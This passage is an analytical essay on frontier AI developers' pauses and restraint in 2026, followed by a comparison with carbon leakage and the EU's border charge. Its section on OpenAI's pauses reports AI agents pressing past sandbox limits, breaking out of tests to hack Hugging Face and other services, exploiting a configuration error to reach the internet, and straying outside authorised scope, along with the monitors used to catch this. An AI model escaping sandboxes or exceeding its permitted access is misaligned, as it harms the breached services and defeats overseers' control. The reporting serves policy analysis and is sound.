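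### Before and after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers introduced Meena and wrote that they were not releasing a public demonstration because of difficulties with safety and bias. A successor, LaMDA, followed in 2021, and from August 2022 Google let small groups try it in a restricted app. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. CNBC reported that at a staff meeting about two weeks later, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose.

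The New York Times reported that by January 2023 Google was planning to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March, within four months of ChatGPT's release. It had been cautious for years while it had no serious rival, so its best response seems to have changed when a rival deployed. Google may also have learned from ChatGPT that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, which would have lowered its estimate of the risk to its reputation.

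Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. The company explained in a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. By then it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Withholding a model for this reason loses its purpose once a rival has released a similar one.

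Neither company limited autonomy, since the chatbots of 2022 only answered questions. The delays did not shut either company out of the market, and by September 2026 Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the AI race. Neither company fell too far behind to recover, but two companies that survived are weak evidence that a late start is harmless.

### Promises that depend on rivals

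OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and the safeguards each one requires. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

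In the deployment game, this amounts to believing that a second deployment adds little danger to the first (t is close to s), in which case a firm does best to deploy once its rival has. The belief is fairly plausible for misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so a better guarded model may not help him much. It is much less plausible for loss of control, because each developer's agents could escape separately. The clause also ties OpenAI's requirements to the least careful developer with a dangerous model. The clause may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

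Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But a footnote in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

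In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It now argues that if one developer "paused development to implement safety measures" while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

By this reasoning, joint deployment is better than lone restraint, for the public as well as for the company. That ranking rules out both a game of chicken and restraint as a dominant strategy, but leaves open whether Anthropic would hold back if everyone else did. The exception for a large lead fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take as much care as its lead allows.

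The argument for continuing depends on Anthropic being more careful than the developers that would overtake it. Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, but they can't all be right about that.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI described problems with a new model that could pursue an objective through repeated attempts over a long period. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox (test environment). The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI published examples of this behavior and its responses to them. The problem came from the model's autonomy, and the same persistence is much of what makes an agent worth deploying.

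The same month, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored code execution in a more restricted form, then reviewed each kind of work separately.

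OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

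The new safeguards stayed in place after the pause ended. Automated monitors now check the actions and reasoning of OpenAI's more capable models when they use tools in training and tests. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The agents are closely supervised, although nobody approves each step.

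OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. A rival that skipped monitoring could do about a fifth more of that work on the same chips. If this advantage were the whole autonomy premium in the two-firm game with s = 0.8, it would be below the threshold premium at m = 1 and m = 2 but above it at m = 5. The comparison probably overstates the pressure to defect, because the monitored work is only part of what a developer does.

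OpenAI had a separate reason to delay its next model, Astra. On 7 August it announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

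The delay lasted less than a month. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and soon began releasing Astra to selected users, but limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It reported that Astra did not try to attack the surrounding security systems in a test where its predecessor had done so 56% of the time. OpenAI also restricted the released model's autonomy. If a monitor stops a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before Astra continues, while a task run through a developer's own software ends. OpenAI warned that these stops could interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

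On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and internal use of its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI sent teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used.

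OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that it had resumed training, so for 22 days its rivals may have thought it was still holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms keep each other restrained only if each learns quickly enough what the other is doing. The quality of the repairs was also uncertain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

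Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a whole product because of how it behaved as an agent is closer to restraint over autonomy than a delay over cyber skills alone, but a developer that withholds a model from customers may still use it for its own research.

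### The call to pace the frontier

By August 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, counted over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies among the signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi described this as a call to prepare to potentially slow down, which commits nobody to a date or a speed.

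Critics objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The request makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, because each company wants a common rule and none wants to stop alone. But a company that never intended to stop could make the same request without giving anything up.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was now helping to build its successors and that a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

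- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

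Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Amodei argued that slowing down together would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, which holds if they all slow equally.

Rivals responded within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators and said companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though he thought the details needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Elon Musk first replied, "Dario is right". He later said research was unlikely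 to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Musk's version might make a joint slowdown harder, because developers that keep advancing in private can build hidden leads, which undermine pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

Altman's reply is the clearest case of one developer matching another's restraint, and he gave it on the day the essay appeared. But he matched only the commitment to inspection. Evaluators cost money and may see trade secrets, but they do not by themselves delay a model. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that even this commitment has shrunk in practice, with the developers letting evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access.

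Amodei's position also gave him reasons to want a slowdown. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when it called for one. A leader gains more than a follower from a rule that freezes their relative positions, so its support for such a rule is weaker evidence of sincerity. Support from companies that were behind is stronger evidence, but Musk's qualification weakens it.

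The governments that could impose a common rule were less supportive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on four layers of safety controls and audits. Like a common rule, it covers most of the leading American developers. But it contains no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

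### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day rule

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to better protect the model against theft. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

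That warning is better evidence of Anthropic's beliefs than a public essay or the Davos statements, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. It suggests Anthropic thought it was giving something up. But prospectuses list many unlikely risks, so the warning doesn't show how large a loss the company expected.

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that Anthropic's delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work was not far enough along by January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also postponed the full internal use of one model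 and paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic adopted another rule as an experiment, aimed at the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. The rule is broader than a limit on autonomy because it bars researchers from using the new model even for advice. Work on safety, security and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) is exempt.

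Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In the earlier example from Burtsev's formula, a small lead takes at least 10 months to double. Adding 14 days to the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research raises that minimum to about 11 months, and adding 90 days raises it to about 15. These increases are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

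Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. He supposes that AI might reach a critical level of capability after six more generations of Claude, in which case the rule would delay that point by at most 84 days in total. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days per generation would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

Outsiders can't easily verify either measure. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. METR's assessments, which Anthropic agreed to in October, could help if METR has enough access. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and argued that self-regulation is not enough because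 one noncompliant company could endanger the public.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which would no longer apply if they stopped too. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely, would apply even if every rival stopped. Thezvi complains that Amodei has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, the choice between a full pause and continued development is a deadlock for him, even though he would prefer a slower pace for all to a race.

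Amodei attributes much of Anthropic's influence to what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic over another employer, the company asks them to tell that employer which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says the employer then almost always takes more interest in those practices. If he is right, some restraint gives a company an advantage in hiring, and rivals copy it for selfish reasons. This probably works best for practices that barely slow a company down. Amodei concedes that it also works better for a leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

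### Whether rivals slowed down

Every interruption in 2026 was unilateral, meaning that no developer made its own conditional on another developer doing the same. The table shows how long each interruption lasted and what rivals did during it.

| What the developer held back | How long | Did it limit autonomy? | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | February to June | No | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro |
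| OpenAI: training of models for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Partly, through limits on tools and internet access | Anthropic paused some higher-risk training |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Partly, by stopping agents used in research | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release shelved | Only indirectly | Google released several Gemini 4 models |
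| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | No | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its own models had also breached other organisations' systems during tests, so it had reason to pause regardless of what OpenAI did. It may therefore have been responding to the same danger as OpenAI rather than matching OpenAI's pause.

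The releases are equally hard to interpret. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, so it must have finished nearly all the work on the model before then. Google's releases are better evidence because they continued for longer. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan piece mocking Amodei's proposal. Google evidently kept releasing products while Anthropic delayed, but product releases reveal little about whether it slowed the training of its next model.

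Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the delay, and released new versions of two of them on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Because the delay affected only future products, it was easier for the company to afford and harder for customers to notice.

### Why the cost of restraint is still unknown

In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. On its release in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored one point above GPT-5.5 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A lead that small is consistent with his account, but it could equally mean that Anthropic's earlier lead was smaller than he thought.

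Rankings are too coarse to show the effect of most of these pauses. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models equates four months with about eight points on the index. At that rate, an 11-day pause would set a developer back less than one point, and a six-week delay about three. Three points could decide first place, but the lead has recently changed about every seven weeks, so a developer that loses it after a pause might have lost it anyway. The index also omits unreleased models, so a developer that delays a release looks weaker than it is.

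Revenue responds even more slowly. Customers in December 2026 are paying for models that finished training months earlier, so Anthropic's delay can't reduce sales until the postponed model would have been ready. Even then, the loss may be hard to separate from the effects of new products, prices and growing demand. If Gan's illustrative value for the effect of a head start were right, a six-week delay would lower a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize against two equal rivals from 33% to 31%.

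Share prices react immediately to a developer's decisions, but they also react to everything else that affects the company. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay. Funds that track MSCI's stock indexes also had to buy the shares that day, because the company was being added to those indexes. Investors had known about the delay since October, and they may have expected it to prevent an expensive accident as well as to slow the next model.

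The effect of a pause is also harder to estimate when the pause follows an accident. If OpenAI had carried on training in July with the same weak defences, it might have suffered another breach, with lawsuits or a forced shutdown. Its growth before the incident is therefore a poor guide to what it would have achieved without the pause. A rival that never paused would be a better comparison, but the two leading developers both interrupted their work in August, and Google differs from them in its products, customers and finances.

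## Carbon leakage and border charges as a precedent

Nobody yet knows what an AI developer loses by pausing alone, but economists have studied a similar question about carbon emissions for decades. When one country makes its factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, emissions in other countries may rise as a result. The leakage rate is that rise divided by the cut at home. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and this causes other countries to emit 20 tonnes more, the leakage rate is 20% and the world emits 80 tonnes less. At a rate above 100%, the policy would raise world emissions. The rate is negative if foreign emissions fall too.

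### How emissions leak

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on systems that cap total emissions and make companies hold a tradable permit for each tonne they emit. The best-known cause of leakage is competition. A steelmaker that has to buy permits may lose customers to foreign rivals and may later build its next plant abroad.

Emissions can also leak through fuel markets. If Europe burns less coal, the world price of coal falls and other countries burn more. This would happen even if every European steelworks kept all its customers, so a charge on imported steel can't prevent it.

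Technology can make leakage negative. A carbon price encourages companies to develop cleaner methods. Foreign companies may then adopt these methods to save money or because their own governments copy the policy. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies under local carbon trading systems also cut emissions at sites the rules didn't cover.

A policy can leak within a country too, if it exempts small firms and work moves to them. A national policy can also leak into a larger system. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimates a leakage rate of around 70% for a carbon tax on the whole Danish economy, and attributes it to EU climate policies. The EU's emissions cap probably explains much of this, since firms elsewhere in Europe can emit more by using the permits that Danish firms no longer need.

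### What models predict and what happened

In the 25 modelling studies that Chen and colleagues could compare, leakage rates ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. Most of the studies simulate whole economies, with prices, trade and production adjusting to the policy. Estimates from these whole-economy models were about 17 percentage points lower than those from narrower models, which often cover only electricity or one heavy industry.

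The predicted leakage rate falls as participation widens, by about 4.7 percentage points if a policy covers a further 10% of world emissions. One study predicted that leakage through competition would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. The level of the carbon price made almost no difference.

Studies of what happened after the EU introduced its emissions trading system in 2005 have found much less leakage through trade. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence of leakage in the value or carbon content of traded goods. *Carbon Leakage and Competitiveness of Cement and Steel Industries* found that the carbon price had no significant effect on net imports of cement and steel during the system's first two phases. Demand at home and abroad explained the trade flows. Wang and Kuusi, in *Trade flows, carbon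 leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, did find some leakage in newer data. When Chen and colleagues pooled the most reliable studies, the average effect on trade was 3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

The evidence on investment is less reassuring. Pooled studies from Europe and China show that companies under emissions trading systems invested more outside them. The effect seems to have been narrow in Germany, where the vast majority of regulated companies with foreign operations did not increase their investment outside the EU because of the system, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*. Chen and colleagues report that investment moved most in industries that trade heavily, need less capital or can relocate easily. In China's regional pilots, investment moved even though permit prices averaged only $5 a tonne.

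The forecasts and the results differ partly because the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, so most of them never faced the full cost that a model might assume. The low leakage found in those years therefore doesn't show how much there would have been without the free permits. The two kinds of study also measure different things. Trade data can't show how much extra coal other countries burned because Europe's demand had fallen, while many models leave out relocation because they assume that capital can't move between countries.

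Electricity is an exception because forecasts and later evidence agree fairly well. One model put leakage from California's trading system at 45%. Studies of a similar system in the north-eastern United States found that power companies imported more electricity from gas plants just outside the system. Electricity is the same product wherever it comes from and crosses state lines easily.

The EU has kept its carbon price for two decades while many of its trading partners had none. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) reports that emissions covered by the system have fallen by roughly 47%, though other policies and economic changes contributed to that fall. The EU's restraint has lasted, but with a great deal of protection for the firms most likely to lose from it.

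### The EU's border charge

The EU is replacing free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). The charge took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*. ICAP, a forum for governments with carbon markets, says the charge applies to importers that bring in at least 50 tonnes of these goods a year.

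An importer must find out how much carbon dioxide the foreign plant emitted in making the goods (their embedded emissions). National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) explains that the plant can report its own figures, which an accredited verifier must check. The verifier normally visits the plant in the first year and at least every two years after that. Without verified figures, the importer uses a default value for the product and country, usually with a mark-up, so a plant that is cleaner than average benefits from reporting verified figures.

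The importer then has to buy a certificate for each tonne of embedded emissions, minus two deductions. The first matches the free permits that European producers still receive, and the second credits any carbon price that the goods' producer has already paid abroad. Rules from November 2026 recognise carbon pricing in countries such as China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom, but they count only what a producer paid after rebates and free allowances, according to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*.

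Suppose a firm imports 1,000 tonnes of steel with embedded emissions of 2,000 tonnes, and a certificate costs €80. (The price for the third quarter of 2026 was €82.32, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*.) A European producer would once have received free permits for 1,400 tonnes of those emissions. A 2.5% cut leaves 1,365, so the importer owes 635 certificates. If the foreign producer has paid €8,000 in carbon tax, the importer owes 100 fewer. The remaining 535 cost €42,800, or about €43 per tonne of steel. Once European producers receive no free permits, the importer will owe 1,900 certificates, which would cost €152 per tonne of steel.

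The EU is reducing free permits by 2.5% a year in 2026 and 2027, so for now the charge is small and European producers keep most of their old protection. Under the original law, the cuts then get faster and free permits end in 2034.

No importer has paid the border charge yet, so it is too early to know whether it reduces leakage. Certificates go on sale in February 2027, and importers must hand over the first by 30 September or pay a penalty of €100 for each tonne left uncovered, according to Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, a border charge lowers the leakage rate by about eight percentage points, well short of eliminating it.

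The EU is already closing gaps in the scheme. A foreign manufacturer can avoid the charge by turning steel into springs or household articles before exporting it. On 1 December 2026 negotiators for the Council of the EU and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 such products to the scheme from 2028. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports that this would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. The deal also targets "resource shuffling", in which a producer sends its cleanest steel to Europe and sells the rest elsewhere without reducing its total emissions.

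### A club with a penalty for staying out

CBAM charges a foreign country only for the carbon in what it sells to Europe, which may be a small part of its emissions. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a penalty that would give countries a stronger reason to cut the rest.

In his simplest model, each country sets a carbon price that reflects only the damage it suffers itself. If ten countries of equal size do this, each charges a tenth of the price that would be best for all of them. With the real sizes of the world's economies, the average price is about 12% of the best price. Voluntary pacts help only a little, because a larger pact requires each member to cut more, which makes leaving more attractive. When the countries are identical, no pact of more than three countries is stable.

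Members of Nordhaus's club agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside. The tariff ignores how much carbon the goods contain, because its purpose is to make countries join. Nordhaus simulated 15 countries and regions choosing whether to do so, with tariffs from 0 to 10%. Nobody joined a club without a tariff. The results with one depended on the carbon price:

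| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All join with a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All join with a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | A tariff of 5% secures over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Few join except at the highest tariffs |

In one example, every other rich country has joined a club with a $25 carbon price. The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside if there were a 4% tariff.

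The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price while the tariff stays the same. When few countries join, the tariff also affects less of an outsider's trade. Nordhaus assumes that countries outside the club do not retaliate, and he presents the results as an extended example rather than a draft treaty.

A club of states that limited AI agents would face a similar problem. Suppose each of ten equal states could raise its income by 2% by lifting the limit, and each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.3% of its income. A state facing six members would lose 1.8% and stay out, while a state facing seven would lose 2.1% and join. Seven states therefore have to commit before the tariffs alone make membership worthwhile. If the gain from agents grew to 3%, even tariffs from all nine other states wouldn't be enough, since they would cost an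 outsider only 2.7%. The gain could easily grow that much, because the income that a tool-only economy gives up in Sytsma's model increases every year.

### What would leak from a limit on AI agents

The leakage formula also works for AI if there is something to count. In the earlier example, Alder kept its clerks and lost half its clients to Birch. Alder's fraudulent payments fell from 10 a day to 1, while Birch's rose from 10 to 15, so the leakage rate was 5/9, or 56%. When Birch added a check that brought its total back to 10, the rate fell to zero. In Gan's model, leakage was negative when one lab almost stopped its research, because its rivals slowed down too.

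Suppose a state requires every bookkeeping firm on its territory to have a person approve each payment. The work would probably move abroad first, because bookkeeping crosses borders even more easily than electricity and clients can send their files to a foreign firm whose agents work unsupervised. If the firms respond like the industries that relocated because of carbon prices, they might soon follow, since a firm like Birch has no furnace to leave behind.

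Researchers who want to build autonomous agents, and the laboratories that employ them, could also move. Nobody seems to have measured how many would leave because of such a limit. Losing many of them would matter more than losing the same amount of bookkeeping work, because it could speed up agent development elsewhere.

Chips could play the role that coal plays in carbon leakage. If manufacturers can't expand production quickly, every chip that one country doesn't buy is available to another. But a limit on autonomy may free few chips, because tool AI needs them too. The limit could also benefit other countries, because firms that have to keep people in charge have a reason to invent faster methods of checking AI's work, and foreign firms might copy those methods.

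Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory releases it, but the harm from AI agents can be much more local. If a state requires a person to approve each payment from its residents' bank accounts, the rule protects those accounts wherever the bookkeeping is done, and the same rule abroad would add little to that protection. Leakage is a much bigger problem for dangers that cross borders, such as an agent that disables an international payment network. If safety there depends on the least careful firm, one firm abroad could cancel the whole benefit of a state's limits on agents.

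### Measuring autonomy at the border

To copy CBAM, the state would have to charge foreign firms for the human checks they skip. If checking a file costs 30p in wages, a charge of 30p on each unchecked file would remove the foreign firm's cost advantage, but not its speed advantage. But the finished accounts don't pass through customs, and even if they did, customs officers couldn't tell from them whether a person had approved the payments.

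| | Carbon in steel | Autonomy in bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | None agreed, perhaps actions without approval |
| Evidence | Fuel, electricity and furnace output | Logs that the firm keeps itself |
| Time needed to change it | Often years, to replace a furnace | Seconds, to change a setting |
| Harm from one unit | The same everywhere | Depends on the action and on who is checking |

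Some of CBAM's methods would still help. The state could assume that every foreign service is unsupervised unless an accredited inspector confirms otherwise, just as CBAM uses default values. But an inspector who sees clerks approving payments one day can't be sure that they do so the next, or that they read what they approve. A false declaration would save the firm 30p a file. If inspectors exposed one in 20 false declarations, the fine would have to exceed £6 a file to deter them.

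The state could instead test the results by sending the firm files that contain known errors. If clerks usually catch 80% of such errors, a firm that uses them should correct about 160 out of 200, while a firm that catches 40% would correct about 80. This test would reveal poor checking, but it wouldn't show whether a person or a second AI system did the checking. That may be enough if the state wants to protect clients from fraud, but not if it fears that agents will escape control, because an agent can keep perfect accounts and still be dangerous.

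Resource shuffling would be easy too, since a foreign firm could assign its human clerks to clients in the restrained state and use agents for everyone else. Those clients would get the protection they paid for, but the danger to the shared payment network would hardly change.

Under a uniform tariff of the kind Nordhaus proposes, members would only have to decide whether a country has an adequate limit on autonomy and enforces it, not measure autonomy in each service. That is still hard to judge, since a government could pass such a limit into law and then ignore violations by its own firms.

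### Published proposals

Few writers have compared AI policy with carbon policy in any detail, and no one seems to have published an argument for a border charge on autonomy. Christoph's proposal is the closest to a carbon market. A regulator would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits to use it. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run.

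Christoph chooses computing power because cloud companies already meter and bill it. This solves the measurement problem, but a tool and an agent can use the same amount of computing power, so permits could slow the development of capable models without affecting how many payments Birch's software makes on its own. Christoph acknowledges that computing power isn't the same as harm and that developers might split up their training runs to avoid the rules. He suggests that coalitions of countries could recognise each other's audits, but he doesn't propose a charge on services from countries that stay out. If one country adopted the permits alone, developers could train their models elsewhere.

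*Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes taxing autonomous AI to limit its harmful effects, as a supplement to direct regulation. Marquette Today's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with the older idea of a robot tax, meant mainly to raise money for workers displaced by machines. A tax on autonomy would give firms like Birch a reason to keep some human approval. To extend this tax to imports, a government would have to measure autonomy abroad and would face all the difficulties described above.

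### The EU AI Act's reach abroad

The EU already regulates foreign AI in another way, through its AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act imposes duties that depend on how risky an AI system is. It applies to any company that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and to foreign providers and users of a system if its output is used in the EU.

For example, a European bank might send loan applications to a company in Singapore, whose AI scores them and sends back the results. The AI never operates in Europe, but its scores affect Europeans. The Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the company can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by working from abroad. A foreign provider of such a system must also appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the authorities someone to contact.

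The EU AI Act requires foreign firms to meet conditions, whereas CBAM imposes a charge. A steelmaker can keep its old furnace and pay for the emissions, but a provider of high-risk AI can't pay to leave out human oversight. CBAM also gives credit for a carbon price paid abroad, while foreign AI rules don't reduce a provider's obligations under the Act.

Even so, the Act limits autonomy much less than a tool-only rule would. People must be able to oversee, override and stop a high-risk system, but they don't generally have to approve each action. The strictest exception is for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for public authorities. Ordinary bookkeeping is probably not high-risk, so the Act wouldn't stop Birch from dismissing its clerks.

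The Act deals better with services than with the other things that might leak. It generally does not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market, and it can't stop a developer from moving abroad and serving customers there. Enforcement also depends on authorities learning that a foreign AI system produced something used in Europe. Large companies with European customers have a lot to lose by hiding this, but authorities may never notice a small firm that does the accounts for a few clients online.

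Individual users can also get around national limits. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority raised privacy concerns about ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew it from the country for about four weeks. Italians could still reach it through a virtual private network, which makes an internet connection appear to come from another country.

### Exports, retaliation and trade law

A charge on imports protects domestic firms only in their home market. If Alder sells half its services abroad, it still has to compete there with firms that use agents. European steelmakers have the same complaint about CBAM. The European Parliament has backed a temporary fund to support producers in export markets from 2027 to 2029, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament pushes for stricter carbon rules, new fund to shield exporters*. A state could similarly subsidise Alder's clerks, or exempt its foreign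 business from the limit. An exemption costs the state nothing and is reasonable if the main danger is to each firm's own clients, but it defeats much of the limit's purpose if the danger is to an international payment network.

Other countries may retaliate against a tariff. Nordhaus would change trade law to forbid retaliation against club members, but that requires the consent of the countries the tariff is meant to punish. He also argues that a modest tariff works because the countries that impose it gain from it, whereas many sanctions hurt both sides. Refusing a rival's best AI would hurt both sides, because it would deprive a country's own firms of useful software. A tariff on ordinary goods would avoid this harm, but a country that depends on foreign AI models would still be vulnerable if its suppliers cut it off.

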